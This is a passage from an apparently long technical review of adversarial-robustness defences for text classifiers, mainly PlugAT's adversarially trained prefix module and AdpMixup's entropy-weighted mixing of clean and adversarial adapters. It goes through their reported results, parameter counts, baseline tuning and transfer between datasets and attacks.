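| IMDB, PlugAT | 93.9% | 36.1% | 32.8% | 44.7% |

PlugAT had the highest accuracy in five of the six combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TextBugger on SST-2, where PGD and FreeLB did better. PlugAT's clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the ordinary classifier's.

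Most of PlugAT's leads over other defenses are small. On IMDB, PlugAT classified 361 of 1,000 attacked reviews correctly under TextFooler, while PGD classified 345. If the two scores were independent, the choice of reviews alone would give that difference a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is more than the 1.6-point lead. On SST-2, PlugAT's 4.3-point lead over PGD is roughly 2.3 standard errors, and its 2.5-point lead over InfoBERT is about 1.3. These calculations leave out the variation between training runs, which Zheng and colleagues don't report. The gains over the undefended classifier, 16 points on SST-2 and 24 on IMDB, are far too large to be chance.

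None of these classifiers is robust in absolute terms. TextFooler attacks still succeeded on about 78% of the SST-2 sentences that PlugAT had classified correctly.

PlugAT also trained 4.1 times as fast as PGD on SST-2 and 6.1 times as fast on IMDB, compared with 2.1 and 3.4 times for FreeLB. Freezing does not speed up the search for perturbations, so much of PlugAT's speed may come from taking only two steps in that search. Zheng and colleagues don't state how many steps the baselines took. In Flooding-X, Liu and colleagues gave every adversarial baseline five steps.

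### Which parts provide the robustness

Zheng and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran TextFooler on SST-2 again:

| Version | Clean | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Full PlugAT | 92.6% | 20.8% |
| Without the rejection rule | 91.5% | 21.5% |
| Without the input vectors | 92.1% | 16.7% |
| Without the layer vectors | 91.9% | 6.3% |
| No module | 92.5% | 4.9% |

The layer vectors provide nearly all the protection. With only the five input vectors, accuracy under attack was 1.4 points higher than with no module, a gain of about 12 sentences out of 872. This fits Li and Liang's argument that vectors at every layer can do more than vectors at the input. But five vectors are a very short prompt, and Zheng and colleagues didn't report a longer one on its own, so the result doesn't rule out soft prompts in general as a defence.

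The input vectors seem to be useful mainly in combination with the layer vectors. Adding them to the layer vectors raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points, about three times the gain they achieved alone. Zheng and colleagues also plotted accuracy by epoch, and it started higher and fluctuated less with the input vectors. Without them, the module scored 16.7%, almost the same as PGD on all the weights, so PlugAT's lead over PGD in this test depends on the five input vectors, or on luck in one of the training runs.

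The evidence for the rejection rule is weaker. Removing it lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points (about 10 sentences) and raised accuracy under attack by 0.7 points (about 6 sentences). The direction of both changes is plausible, since a rule that filters out harsher perturbations should favour clean accuracy over robustness. But repeated training runs could easily differ by that much, and Zheng and colleagues tested the rule on only one dataset.

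On both datasets, accuracy under attack rose as they increased the number of layer vectors to 35, then fell slightly beyond that. They used 35 in the main experiments and seem to have chosen it on the same SST-2 development set they used for the reported scores. That gives PlugAT a small advantage over baselines with fixed settings.

Zheng and colleagues didn't train the same module on unaltered text, so their ablation can't separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the effect of adding and training 40 vectors. Yang and Liu's ordinary prefixes give little reason to expect extra vectors alone to add robustness, but those prefixes were in a different model and had to learn the whole task.

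### How many parameters the finished module needs

Zheng and colleagues report 9.9 million trainable parameters, or 9.1% of BERT's 109 million. This is surprisingly many for 40 vectors at a time, and nearly all of the parameters belong to the network that generates the layer vectors.

The usual implementation of Li and Liang's method, in Hugging Face's PEFT software library, stores a starting vector for each prefix position and passes it through a two-layer network. The network's output contains a key and a value for every layer of the model, so for BERT-base it has 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. With PlugAT's settings, including a middle layer of width 512, the parameters are:

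| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 5 × 768 | 3,840 |
| Starting vectors for the prefix | 35 × 768 | 26,880 |
| Network, first layer | 768 × 512 + 512 | 393,728 |
| Network, second layer | 512 × 18,432 + 18,432 | 9,455,616 |
| Total | | 9,880,064 |

The total rounds to the reported 9.9 million, and the network accounts for 99.7% of it. The starting vectors don't depend on the text, so a developer can save the network's output after training and delete the network, as Li and Liang do. The finished module then contains 35 × 18,432 + 3,840 = 648,960 numbers, which is about 0.6% of BERT's size, or 2.6 MB at four bytes per number.

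The formula printed in *PlugAT* describes a slightly different network from the standard design. It gives a total of about 0.84 million parameters if all the layers share one copy of the network, or about 9.99 million if each layer has its own. The standard design fits the reported figure better than either. In all three cases, the generating network holds at least 98% of the trained parameters.

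The reported 9.1% therefore greatly overstates what a developer would have to store, but it correctly measures what the optimiser had to adjust. The finished module is only about a third larger than Yang and Liu's prefix of 491,520 numbers, so its size is unlikely to explain why it did so much better than their prefix relative to full adversarial training.

### Starting from a trained classifier

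The starting point is a more likely explanation. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm takes "a deployed model" as input, and the caption for their experiment on moving modules between datasets describes the underlying BERT as fine-tuned on the target dataset. So the frozen model in the main experiments was almost certainly a fully fine-tuned classifier too.

All of BERT's weights were therefore trained on the task in an earlier stage, which the 9.1% excludes and the training times probably do too. Excluding it is reasonable for a company that already has the classifier, but someone starting from pretrained BERT would have to run both stages.

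Because PlugAT starts from a trained classifier, its result is evidence only that a small module can make an existing classifier more robust. Yang and Liu tested whether a module in an untouched pretrained model could learn a task and withstand attacks as well as a fully trained model, which PlugAT's result doesn't show. By starting from a trained classifier, PlugAT may also have avoided the long training that seemed to make Yang and Liu's prefix less robust.

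PlugAT may also have had an easier baseline to match. On SST-2, adversarially training all the weights added 12 points under TextFooler in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and 24 points under PWWS in Yang and Liu's. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and attacks were different.

A more informative baseline would adversarially train all the weights of the same fine-tuned BERT, using the same perturbations for the same number of epochs, so that it differed from PlugAT only in which parameters the training could change. Zheng and colleagues describe conventional adversarial training as starting from the pretrained weights, so their baselines probably also differ from PlugAT in their starting weights.

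### Where the baseline scores came from

Zheng and colleagues also seem to have reused some baseline scores from earlier experiments. The FreeLB and InfoBERT scores under attack match, to the last decimal, those in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same lead authors. The average numbers of queries are also identical, such as 1,479.1 per IMDB review for TextFooler against FreeLB. Separate experiments would be unlikely to agree so exactly.

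The scores in *Robust Lottery Tickets* are averages over five random seeds, and its IMDB attacks used 500 reviews. *PlugAT* reports using 1,000 reviews and doesn't mention seeds. The comparison may therefore be between a single run of PlugAT and averages measured on a different sample. That makes a lead of two or three points harder to interpret, though it doesn't necessarily favour PlugAT, since a single run could be unlucky. PGD and TAVAT don't appear in the earlier paper, so Zheng and colleagues may have run those baselines for *PlugAT*.

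### How well the baselines were tuned

Reported results for PGD vary far more than the difference between PGD and PlugAT. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared many defences under the same attack limits, and *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) also used PGD as a baseline. Together with Liu and colleagues' paper and PlugAT, this gives four measurements of BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler:

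| Source | IMDB reviews attacked | Ordinary training | PGD | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 | 12.2% | 34.5% | 22.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 800 | 24.5% | 26.3% | 1.8 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | 10.3% | 26.0% | 15.7 |
| *Information Bottleneck* | 200 | 0.8% | 35.7% | 34.9 |

Some of the variation comes from differences in the attacks. Li and colleagues let TextFooler change at most 10% of the words in an IMDB review, while the *Information Bottleneck* paper set the limit at 15%. SST-2 sentences are short, so a 15% limit lets the attack change very few words. With that limit, an undefended BERT scored 25.3% on SST-2, higher than PlugAT did in Zheng and colleagues' test. We therefore can't rank the defences by comparing accuracies from different papers, and even the gain from a defence within one paper depends on the setup.

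The robustness gained from PGD also depends on the maximum length of the perturbation, which Li and colleagues varied on AG News. A PGD-trained BERT had 21.8% accuracy under TextFooler with a limit of 0.01, 43.6% with a limit of 0.1, and 45.2% with a limit of 1. Clean accuracy did not fall. Removing the limit gave the same result as setting it to 1, because the number and size of the steps already restricted how far the perturbation could move.

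They then removed the limit from FreeLB, gave it more steps, and called the result FreeLB++. On IMDB, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 29.4% to 45.3%, with clean accuracy at 93.2%. They suggest that too few steps cover only a small region around each text, while too many produce training inputs that no longer resemble the original. On AG News, FreeLB++ was most robust at 30 steps, but its clean accuracy peaked at five.

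Zheng and colleagues don't report the limits or the number of steps for their baselines. If they used common settings, a better-tuned PGD or FreeLB could probably have closed a gap of two to four points. More steps might also have improved PlugAT, which took only two, so the right comparison would tune both PlugAT and the baselines.

### Stronger defences that change the whole model

A few months before PlugAT, Liu and colleagues from the same research group published a more robust method, Flooding-X, which uses no adversarial examples. It keeps the training loss from approaching zero by reversing the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a chosen level, set near the point where the model begins to overfit. Under the TextFooler attack, Flooding-X had 34.9% accuracy on SST-2 and 40.5% on IMDB, compared with 16.6% and 26.3% for PGD in the same experiments.

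*Robust Lottery Tickets* scored higher on IMDB, with 55.6%, and reached 26.7% on SST-2. Its method uses adversarial training only to decide which of BERT's weights to delete. It then resets the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tunes them on ordinary text. Deleting the same share of weights at random gave only 7.4% on IMDB and 2.4% on SST-2, so the higher scores depended heavily on which weights were deleted. *PlugAT* doesn't include this method in its comparison, although its FreeLB and InfoBERT baseline results match those in the table that reports these scores. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose how many weights to delete based on the robustness results.

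They conclude that some pretrained weights contribute little to accuracy and may reduce robustness. If that is right, freezing is a disadvantage because a module has to counteract those weights instead of removing them.

Adversarial training of whole models has also improved since PlugAT. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) takes a single gradient step per update and starts each perturbation in the direction of the previous one. On IMDB under TextFooler, it beat the best of four earlier defences by 30.3 points. The four included PGD, InfoBERT and Flooding-X, but not PlugAT.

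## Training separate clean and adversarial adapters and mixing them

A module trained on clean and altered text together has to compromise between them, and training against one attack can weaken protection against another, as happened when Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of training in one reranker. In *ADAPTERS MIXUP*, Nguyen and Le (2024) instead freeze the language model, train one adapter on clean text and a separate one on the altered texts from each known attack, and combine the adapters' weights separately for each input. A developer can cover a new attack by training one more adapter, without changing the others.

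Nguyen and Le call their method AdpMixup, after mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two training examples. Blending two sentences doesn't produce a sentence, so they blend adapters instead.

### How the mixture adapts to each input

Let θ₀ be the frozen weights, Δ_clean the weights of the clean adapter and Δ_adv those of the adversarial one. The classifier for a given input is

θ₀ + β · Δ_clean + (1 − β) · Δ_adv

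where β is the clean adapter's share. To choose β, the method uses the entropy of each adapter's prediction, H = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the label probabilities. Entropy is near zero when a classifier is confident and highest when it gives every label the same probability. Nguyen and Le expect the clean adapter to be confident on ordinary text and unsure on attacked text.

1. Run the clean adapter on 100 clean training texts and record its lowest and highest entropy. Do the same for the adversarial adapter on 100 adversarial training texts.
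2. When a new input arrives, compute its entropy under each adapter, H_clean and H_adv.
3. Turn each entropy into an estimate of the clean share: a_clean = (max_clean − H_clean) / (max_clean − min_clean) and a_adv = (H_adv − min_adv) / (max_adv − min_adv).
4. Set β to the average of the two estimates, build the mixed adapter and classify the input with it.

Nguyen and Le print the formula for a_clean but describe the other only as "minimum normalization", so the version here is the natural reading.

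Here is an example with invented numbers. On the calibration texts, the clean adapter's entropy ranged from 0.02 to 0.42 and the adversarial adapter's from 0.05 to 0.55. A new review arrives. The clean adapter gives about 89% to "positive", an entropy of 0.34, and the adversarial adapter gives about 95% to "negative", an entropy of 0.20. Then

a_clean = (0.42 − 0.34) / 0.40 = 0.20

a_adv = (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.30

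β = (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25

The mixed classifier is θ₀ + 0.25 · Δ_clean + 0.75 · Δ_adv. If a weight is 0.08 in the clean adapter and −0.04 in the adversarial one, its value in the mixed adapter is 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × (−0.04) = −0.01.

An input's entropy can fall outside the calibration range. If the clean adapter's entropy were 0.62, a_clean would be −0.5. This could happen often with attacked text, because adapters are usually confident on their own training texts. An implementation would presumably limit the estimates to between 0 and 1.

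With m known attacks, the method calculates a separate β for each adversarial adapter and averages the m mixtures. If β is 0.25 for one attack and 0.65 for another, the clean adapter gets a weight of 0.45, the first adversarial adapter 0.375 and the second 0.175. No adversarial adapter can get more than 1/m, so with three known attacks, the adapter trained on the attack actually used makes up at most a third of the final mixture.

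The method also slows classification. Each input goes through the clean adapter and all m adversarial adapters before the mixture, so three known attacks require five passes. Texts in the same batch also need different weights.

### Why adapters average better than whole models

ModelSoup, one of Nguyen and Le's baselines, averages the weights of two fully trained models, one trained on clean text and one on adversarial text. The original work on model soups found that averaging helps when the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close together. If they move apart, the average can perform worse than either model. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero.

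Two adapters in the same frozen model share the same pretrained weights θ₀, so averaging the adapters can degrade the corrections they add but can't damage the pretrained features.

The adapters' corrections don't blend in proportion to β, though, because an adapter multiplies two matrices. If we ignore the nonlinear function between the matrices, the mixture in the example contains 0.25² = 6% of the clean adapter's correction and 0.75² = 56% of the adversarial adapter's. The other 38% pairs one adapter's W_down with the other's W_up, which were not trained together. These cross terms do less harm if the adapters' internal units have similar roles, which is more likely if both adapters start from the same random weights.

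AdapterSoup, the other averaging baseline, weights the clean and adversarial adapters equally for every input. Its inventors designed it to handle a new subject area by mixing adapters from several others. Nguyen and Le question how well such mixtures do on new texts from the adapters' own areas in *Generalizability of Mixture of Domain-Specific Adapters* (2024).

### Results against known attacks

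Nguyen and Le used five datasets, all with two labels: MRPC, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), RTE, SST-2 and IMDB. The word-based attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and PSO, which searches for replacements with a swarm of candidate texts. They counted DeepWordBug and TextBugger as character-based, although TextBugger also replaces words. These are the averages for RoBERTa when the training and test texts came from the same attack:

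| Method | Trained weights | Word-based: clean | Word-based: attacked | Character-based: clean | Character-based: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | All | 91.7% | 49.7% | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| Adversarial text only | All | 55.7% | 69.8% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| Conventional adversarial training | All | 89.8% | 65.6% | 89.2% | 71.6% |
| ModelSoup | All | 77.1% | 59.8% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
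| AdapterSoup | Adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% | 90.4% | 72.9% |
| AdpMixup | Adapters | 91.6% | 71.4% | 91.8% | 76.6% |

AdpMixup was more accurate than conventional adversarial training, which trains one model on clean and adversarial texts together, by 5.8 points on word-based attacks and 5.0 on character-based ones. It was also almost as accurate as the ordinary model on clean texts. For word-based attacks, its average lead over conventional adversarial training was 10.5 points on IMDB and 7.8 on RTE, but only 3 to 4.5 on the other three datasets.

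With BERT, AdpMixup scored 66.4% on word-based attacks and 71.0% on character-based ones, compared with 61.1% and 66.9% for conventional training. Choosing β for each input helped less than with RoBERTa, adding 1.8 and 0.8 points to AdapterSoup's scores rather than 4.7 and 3.7. Nguyen and Le suggest that BERT's adapters were too wide, at 256 units instead of 64, but the pretrained models also differ in other ways.

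The gap between ModelSoup and AdapterSoup fits the argument about averaging, but it isn't a fair test of it. The adversarial-only model was close to guessing on ordinary text, so ModelSoup was averaging in a poor classifier. The result also depends heavily on how much each model contributes. *Marrying Adapters and Mixup to Efficiently Enhance the Adversarial Robustness* (Nguyen and Le, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, varied β for whole models in steps of 0.1. With TextFooler training on QNLI, clean accuracy was 49.5% at β = 0.4, 67.1% at 0.5 and 92.6% at 0.6. The later version reports 67.0% for ModelSoup on that task, so it probably used equal shares, and a slightly larger share of the clean model would have greatly improved its clean accuracy.

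### What the comparison with full training leaves out

The clean-only, adversarial-only and conventional baselines train all the model's weights, as do both halves of ModelSoup. The later version of the paper doesn't state this, but the earlier version describes the comparison as one with "training the entire model" and lists separate settings for full fine-tuning and for adapters. The earlier version also reports the scores of clean adapters in a separate table. On RTE, the clean adapter scored 82.7% and the clean-only baseline 85.2%. The later version repeats the 85.2%, so its clean-only baseline is the fully fine-tuned model rather than the adapter.

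None of the baselines trains a single adapter on clean and adversarial text together. AdpMixup differs from conventional adversarial training in at least three ways: it freezes the pretrained weights, trains on clean and adversarial texts separately, and adjusts to each input. Training a single adapter on both kinds of text would isolate the effect of freezing. Another useful comparison would be to train two whole models and switch between them using the entropy rule.

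Results from the two versions of the paper suggest that the rule for choosing β matters more than the freezing. In the earlier version, β did not depend on the input, and the mixed adapters averaged 64.4% on text attacked by TextFooler and PWWS, compared with 66.9% for conventional adversarial training. In the later version, β was chosen for each input, and the mixed adapters averaged 72.9% against the same attacks, compared with 67.6% for conventional adversarial training. The largest change was on RTE, where the mixed adapters' score under TextFooler rose from 48.6% to 76.6%.

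### What a static set can reward

The earlier version also states that the scores come from static adversarial sets made by attacking an original model. The later version seems to use the same sets, since the clean-only model's PWWS scores are identical in both versions on all five datasets.

The detailed results show that these sets can be misleading. Three RoBERTa models trained only on adversarial texts, from TextFooler, BAE and PSO, all scored 68.4% on clean MRPC, which is exactly the share of sentence pairs in the test set that are paraphrases. All three also scored 70.0% on DeepWordBug texts and 72.6% on TextBugger texts, so they almost certainly answered "paraphrase" every time.

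This makes it possible to compare AdpMixup with a classifier that ignores its input:

| Attacked MRPC texts | Always "paraphrase" | Conventional adversarial training | AdpMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 67.2% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| BAE | 65.8% | 60.1% | 65.1% |
| PSO | 63.2% | 60.4% | 62.9% |

On RTE texts altered by PWWS, AdpMixup scored 71.9%, and always giving the same label scored 71.8%, so AdpMixup's score is no evidence that it used the content of those texts. It clearly does use the content of clean texts, because its clean accuracy was 89% on MRPC and 85% on RTE. It also did better than a fixed label on character-based attacks against MRPC, scoring 75.9% under DeepWordBug and 77.5% under TextBugger.

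BERT seems to have learned a different shortcut. After training only on PWWS texts from SST-2, it classified 82.6% of attacked sentences correctly but only 19.3% of clean ones. Guessing would get about half right, so the model had learned to reverse its answers on clean text. Reversal works on a set of mostly successful attacks because the usual signs of sentiment in them point to the wrong label.

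If an adversarial adapter learns similar shortcuts, the entropy rule will apply them mainly to suspicious texts, where they are useful. Adapters may be less prone to learning these shortcuts than full models. In the earlier version, Nguyen and Le plotted accuracy against β and described the changes in accuracy as "more stable and minimal" for adapters than for whole models, which suggests that the adversarial adapters kept more of their clean accuracy.

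The undefended model may not have been tested on attacks generated against it either. Giving the same answer to every example scored 52.7% on the clean RTE test set but 71.8% on the PWWS version, so the attacked set can't contain the whole test set. It probably leaves out texts on which the attack failed. But the clean-only RoBERTa classified 35.4% of that set correctly, which would be impossible if the set contained only texts that this model had misclassified under attack, so the attack probably ran against a different fine-tuned copy.

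### Transfer between attacks

An attacker need not use an attack that the defender has trained on. Nguyen and Le therefore also tested each method on attacks it had not seen. The averages below are for RoBERTa on attacked text:

| Training attack and test attack | Clean text only | Conventional | AdapterSoup | AdpMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word-based attack | 49.7% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 71.4% |
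| Word-based to another word-based | 49.7% | 60.4% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Character-based to word-based | 49.7% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| Same character-based attack | 59.3% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Character-based to the other character-based | 59.3% | 65.8% | 69.2% | 69.7% |
| Word-based to character-based | 59.3% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 65.3% |

One of these averages differs from the paper's summary table, which gives conventional training 65.4% for character-based training tested on PWWS. The detailed scores average 60.4%, so the table's figure looks like a misprint.

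Against word-based attacks, AdpMixup outperforms the clean-only model by 21.7 points when it was trained on the same attack, 16.0 when it was trained on a different word-based attack, and 12.4 when it was trained only on character edits. Its lead over AdapterSoup falls from about 4 points on known attacks to between 0.5 and 1.6 on unknown ones. Most of the protection against an unknown attack comes from including an adversarial adapter in the mixture, and choosing its share for each input adds little.

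With RoBERTa, training on character edits helped more against word substitution (12.4 points) than training on word substitution helped against character edits (6.1 points). With BERT, the gains were nearly equal, at 13.5 and 12.5 points. TextBugger's word replacements don't explain the transfer from character-based to word-based attacks, because RoBERTa adapters trained on DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, averaged 62.9% on the four word-based attacks, compared with 61.4% for those trained on TextBugger.

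Abad Rocamora and colleagues found no such transfer from character edits to TextFooler, perhaps largely because they ran TextFooler against the model being tested instead of using a fixed set of adversarial texts. A shortcut such as reversing the answer would also transfer between fixed sets, whatever attack produced them. BERT trained only on TextBugger texts from SST-2 classified 67.2% of BAE texts correctly, but only 23.2% of clean sentences.

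A single dataset can also dominate an average. AdpMixup averaged 70.4% on BAE texts with a PWWS adapter and 69.6% with a BAE adapter. The PWWS average was higher because of QNLI, where the PWWS adapter scored 83.2% and the BAE adapter 61.6%.

### From one known attack to three

Knowing more attacks helped AdpMixup against an unknown one. Nguyen and Le trained on one, two or three of the word-based attacks and tested on others. These are RoBERTa's scores, with clean accuracy first and accuracy on attacked text second:

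| Known attacks | Conventional | AdapterSoup | AdpMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.9% / 60.4% | 90.6% / 64.7% | 91.6% / 65.7% |
| Two | 90.2% / 61.4% | 87.3% / 62.1% | 89.6% / 68.0% |
| Three | 86.1% / 64.0% | 76.4% / 59.8% | 91.6% / 69.1% |

With three known attacks, AdpMixup scored within 2.3 points of its result when the one known attack was also the test attack. Conventional training gained about as much from the additional attacks as AdpMixup did but lost almost four points of clean accuracy. AdapterSoup got worse on both measures. With equal shares for four adapters, the clean one would have only a quarter of the weight, and AdapterSoup can't raise that share for ordinary text. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for setting the shares separately for each input.

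With BERT, AdpMixup's score on attacked text rose from 60.3% with one known attack to 63.5% with three.

### What the mixing coefficients reveal

Nguyen and Le also use β to characterise an unknown attack. They took 100 texts from each of the six attacks and averaged the β values for RoBERTa's adapters. On word-based attacks, adapters trained on other word-based attacks received larger shares than those trained on character edits, and the reverse was true for character-based attacks. A defender who sees many suspicious texts could use this to guess the kind of attack and decide which texts to collect for a new adapter.

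The clean adapter's estimate, a_clean, is the same whichever adversarial adapter it is paired with, so any difference in β between two adversarial adapters comes from how confident each one is. High confidence doesn't prove that an adapter was trained on the kind of attack in the text. A universal trigger, for example, would still produce a profile even though none of the adapters had trained on one. The averages over 100 texts also don't measure how reliable β is for a single text.

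To save time, the system can use β as an alarm for adversarial texts, running the remaining adapters only when β falls below 0.4. In a test with 1,000 texts, 15% of them adversarial, this missed a quarter of the adversarial texts and lowered overall accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6%. The system needed all the adapters for at most about 30% of the texts, or 300, of which about 112 would be adversarial and 188 ordinary.

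### An attacker who knows the rule

A natural next test would be to run the same attacks live against AdpMixup, with a new β for every query.

The attacks in the test stop as soon as the label flips, so a classifier similar to the victim is often close to undecided about the text, which is when the entropy rule brings in the adversarial adapter. An attacker who knows how the method sets β could instead keep changing words until the clean adapter is confident in the wrong answer.

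In the worked example, suppose the clean adapter assigns 99% probability to the wrong label. Its entropy is 0.056 and a_clean is 0.91. If the attacker also finds wording that leaves the adversarial adapter uncertain, with an entropy of 0.50, a_adv is 0.90. The clean share rises to about 0.9, and the classifier behaves almost as if it were undefended. The additional changes would make the text less faithful to the original, so a strict similarity limit might block many such attacks. But the attacker doesn't need access to the adapters to try this, because a clean classifier trained on similar data could substitute for the clean adapter.

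### Adversarial training of a single adapter

Work since AdpMixup has mostly moved away from mixing in text classifiers. *Mixture of Adversarial LoRAs* (Yang, Liu and Wei, 2024) merges adversarially trained LoRA modules at test time, but for images. *I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) looks for the existing weights most responsible for adversarial errors in a text model and fine-tunes only those, without adding a module.

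Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, adversarially train one adapter or LoRA module at a time, and also BitFit, which trains only a model's bias terms. They use a one-step embedding-space attack that shifts every number in the embeddings by the same amount, ε = 0.0001, in the direction that raises the loss. On a small part of Banking77, a set of customer questions with 77 possible intents, this changed DeBERTa's accuracy by the following number of points:

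| Trained weights | Clean | Word replaced | Word deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapter | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| All | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training suits small modules better, because a fully trained model can overfit to the adversarial examples. But the gains were larger on clean text than on altered text in every row of the table, so the module mainly became a better classifier. The texts were altered at random, without searching for the most harmful changes. The table also gives only gains, so the fully trained model may have gained less because it was already accurate, and it could still be the more accurate of the two.

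Their results for BERT-base show the same pattern. With 5% of the Banking77 training data, adversarial training raised LoRA's clean accuracy from 36.3% to 43.3% and the adapter's from 58.7% to 63.7%. With all the data, the gains were 0.2 points for LoRA and 0.5 for the adapter.

The benefit also depends on choosing the perturbation size ε from a narrow range. With 1,000 training examples, LoRA scored 66.4% without perturbations and 72.9% with ε = 0.0001. It scored 67.4% with ε = 0.00001, 63.0% with ε = 0.001, and 4.4% with ε = 0.01. The 72.9% appears both in this search and in the main results, so Cohen and colleagues probably chose ε using the scores they report.

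For misspellings, they replace the shifted embeddings in part of each batch with real edits. They pick a type of edit at random, apply it at every position in the text, and use the gradient to select the version that should raise the loss most. They tested this with LoRA in DeBERTa on BLESS, a task of naming the relation between two words:

| Training | Clean | Character deleted | Characters swapped | Character doubled |
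|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| Shifted embeddings | 89.8% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| Shifted embeddings and real edits | 89.6% | 65.1% | 62.8% | 72.5% |

Shifting the embeddings barely improved accuracy on misspelled words, as expected if misspellings fall outside the region the shifts cover. Training on real edits raised it by 4 to 6 points and barely reduced clean accuracy. All three test edits were among the seven types used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the module would work on a new kind of typo.

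## Whether robustness carries over to other datasets and tasks

A company that runs many classifiers would save a lot of computation if it could train one defensive module and attach it to all of them. How well this could work depends on how much the classifiers differ. Moving a module to another dataset for the same task, such as a second collection of film reviews, changes only the texts. Moving it to a different task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, also changes the labels. Researchers also use "transfer" to mean making a shared encoder robust and then building ordinary classifiers on it. Nguyen and Le measured a different kind of transfer, between attacks on the same dataset.

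### Exchanging PlugAT's modules

Zheng and colleagues trained PlugAT's defensive prefix on SST-2 and attached it to a BERT classifier that they had fine-tuned on IMDB. They also did the reverse. Accuracy under TextFooler was as follows:

| Classifier and test data | No module | Module from the other dataset | Module from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 12.2% | 34.0% | 36.1% |
| SST-2 | 4.9% | 10.3% | 20.8% |

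The share of the robustness gain that survived the move is

IMDB: (34.0 − 12.2) ÷ (36.1 − 12.2) = 21.8 ÷ 23.9 ≈ 91%

SST-2: (10.3 − 4.9) ÷ (20.8 − 4.9) = 5.4 ÷ 15.9 ≈ 34%

The 91% is uncertain because the two IMDB scores differ by only 2.1 points, about the standard error for two samples of 1,000 reviews. The true share could easily be 80% or 100%. The loss on SST-2 is far too large to be sampling error. The asymmetry is smaller if we count the attacker's queries instead, with the module keeping about 79% of its effect on IMDB and 52% on SST-2. Clean accuracy was almost the same with either module on IMDB, but on SST-2 it was 91.4% with the IMDB module and 92.6% with the classifier's own.

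Zheng and colleagues compare these results with whole models that they trained on one dataset and tested on the other:

| Trained on, tested on | Method | Clean | TextFooler | Gain over undefended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, IMDB | Ordinary | 90.8% | 2.0% | |
| SST-2, IMDB | FreeLB | 89.2% | 22.5% | 20.5 |
| SST-2, IMDB | PGD | 89.9% | 20.0% | 18.0 |
| SST-2, IMDB | PlugAT | 93.8% | 34.0% | 21.8 |
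| IMDB, SST-2 | Ordinary | 86.7% | 3.2% | |
| IMDB, SST-2 | FreeLB | 87.8% | 4.5% | 1.3 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | PGD | 88.5% | 5.4% | 2.2 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | PlugAT | 91.4% | 10.3% | 5.4 |

PlugAT scores far higher here, partly because the comparison is uneven. Its IMDB classifier had learned the task from IMDB reviews, and only the module came from SST-2, whereas the PGD and FreeLB models had never trained on IMDB reviews. Undefended classifiers score 12.2% under attack when trained on IMDB and 2.0% when trained on SST-2. This difference accounts for about 10 of the 14 points between PlugAT and PGD. All three methods gained about 20 points on IMDB over their own undefended versions. A fairer test would adversarially train a whole model on SST-2, fine-tune it on ordinary IMDB reviews and then attack it.

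Models trained in full show the same asymmetry as PlugAT. PGD training on SST-2 gave 18.0 points on IMDB, compared with 22.3 from PGD training on IMDB itself. PGD training on IMDB gave only 2.2 points on SST-2, compared with 11.6 from training on SST-2 itself. The asymmetry therefore probably comes from the datasets or the form of adversarial training, not from the small size of PlugAT's module.

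One possible explanation is the limit on the perturbation. PlugAT caps the norm of the perturbation to the whole text at 0.1. Spread evenly, that allows 0.1 ÷ √25 = 0.02 per token in a 25-token sentence, but only 0.1 ÷ √225 ≈ 0.007 in a 225-token review. A module trained on short sentences would therefore be trained against larger changes to each token. If this is the reason, a separate limit for each token, as in TAVAT, should improve transfer from IMDB to SST-2.

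### Why the module might transfer

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the module transfers because the two datasets are similar, and that adversarial training may generate similar adversarial examples on both. These explanations overlap, since similar texts would tend to produce similar adversarial examples, but they lead to different predictions for other tasks. The module should do little for a news-topic classifier if it depends on what film reviews have in common, but it should help there too if BERT is vulnerable to much the same shifts whatever the labels are.

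Attaching the SST-2 module to an AG News classifier would test whether robustness carries over to a task other than sentiment, and attaching it to a Yelp classifier would test whether it carries over to sentiment outside film reviews. A more direct check would be to record the shifts that most damage the IMDB classifier, apply them to the same words in the SST-2 classifier, and see whether the loss rises. Transferring a module trained on unaltered text would also help show whether part of the gain comes from adding vectors of any kind.

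Some evidence counts against the idea that classifiers share adversarial examples. On IMDB, the texts that Jin and colleagues had used to fool other networks barely affected BERT. But those networks differed in design from BERT, whereas both of PlugAT's classifiers started from the same pretrained BERT, so they may share more weaknesses.

### Different tasks

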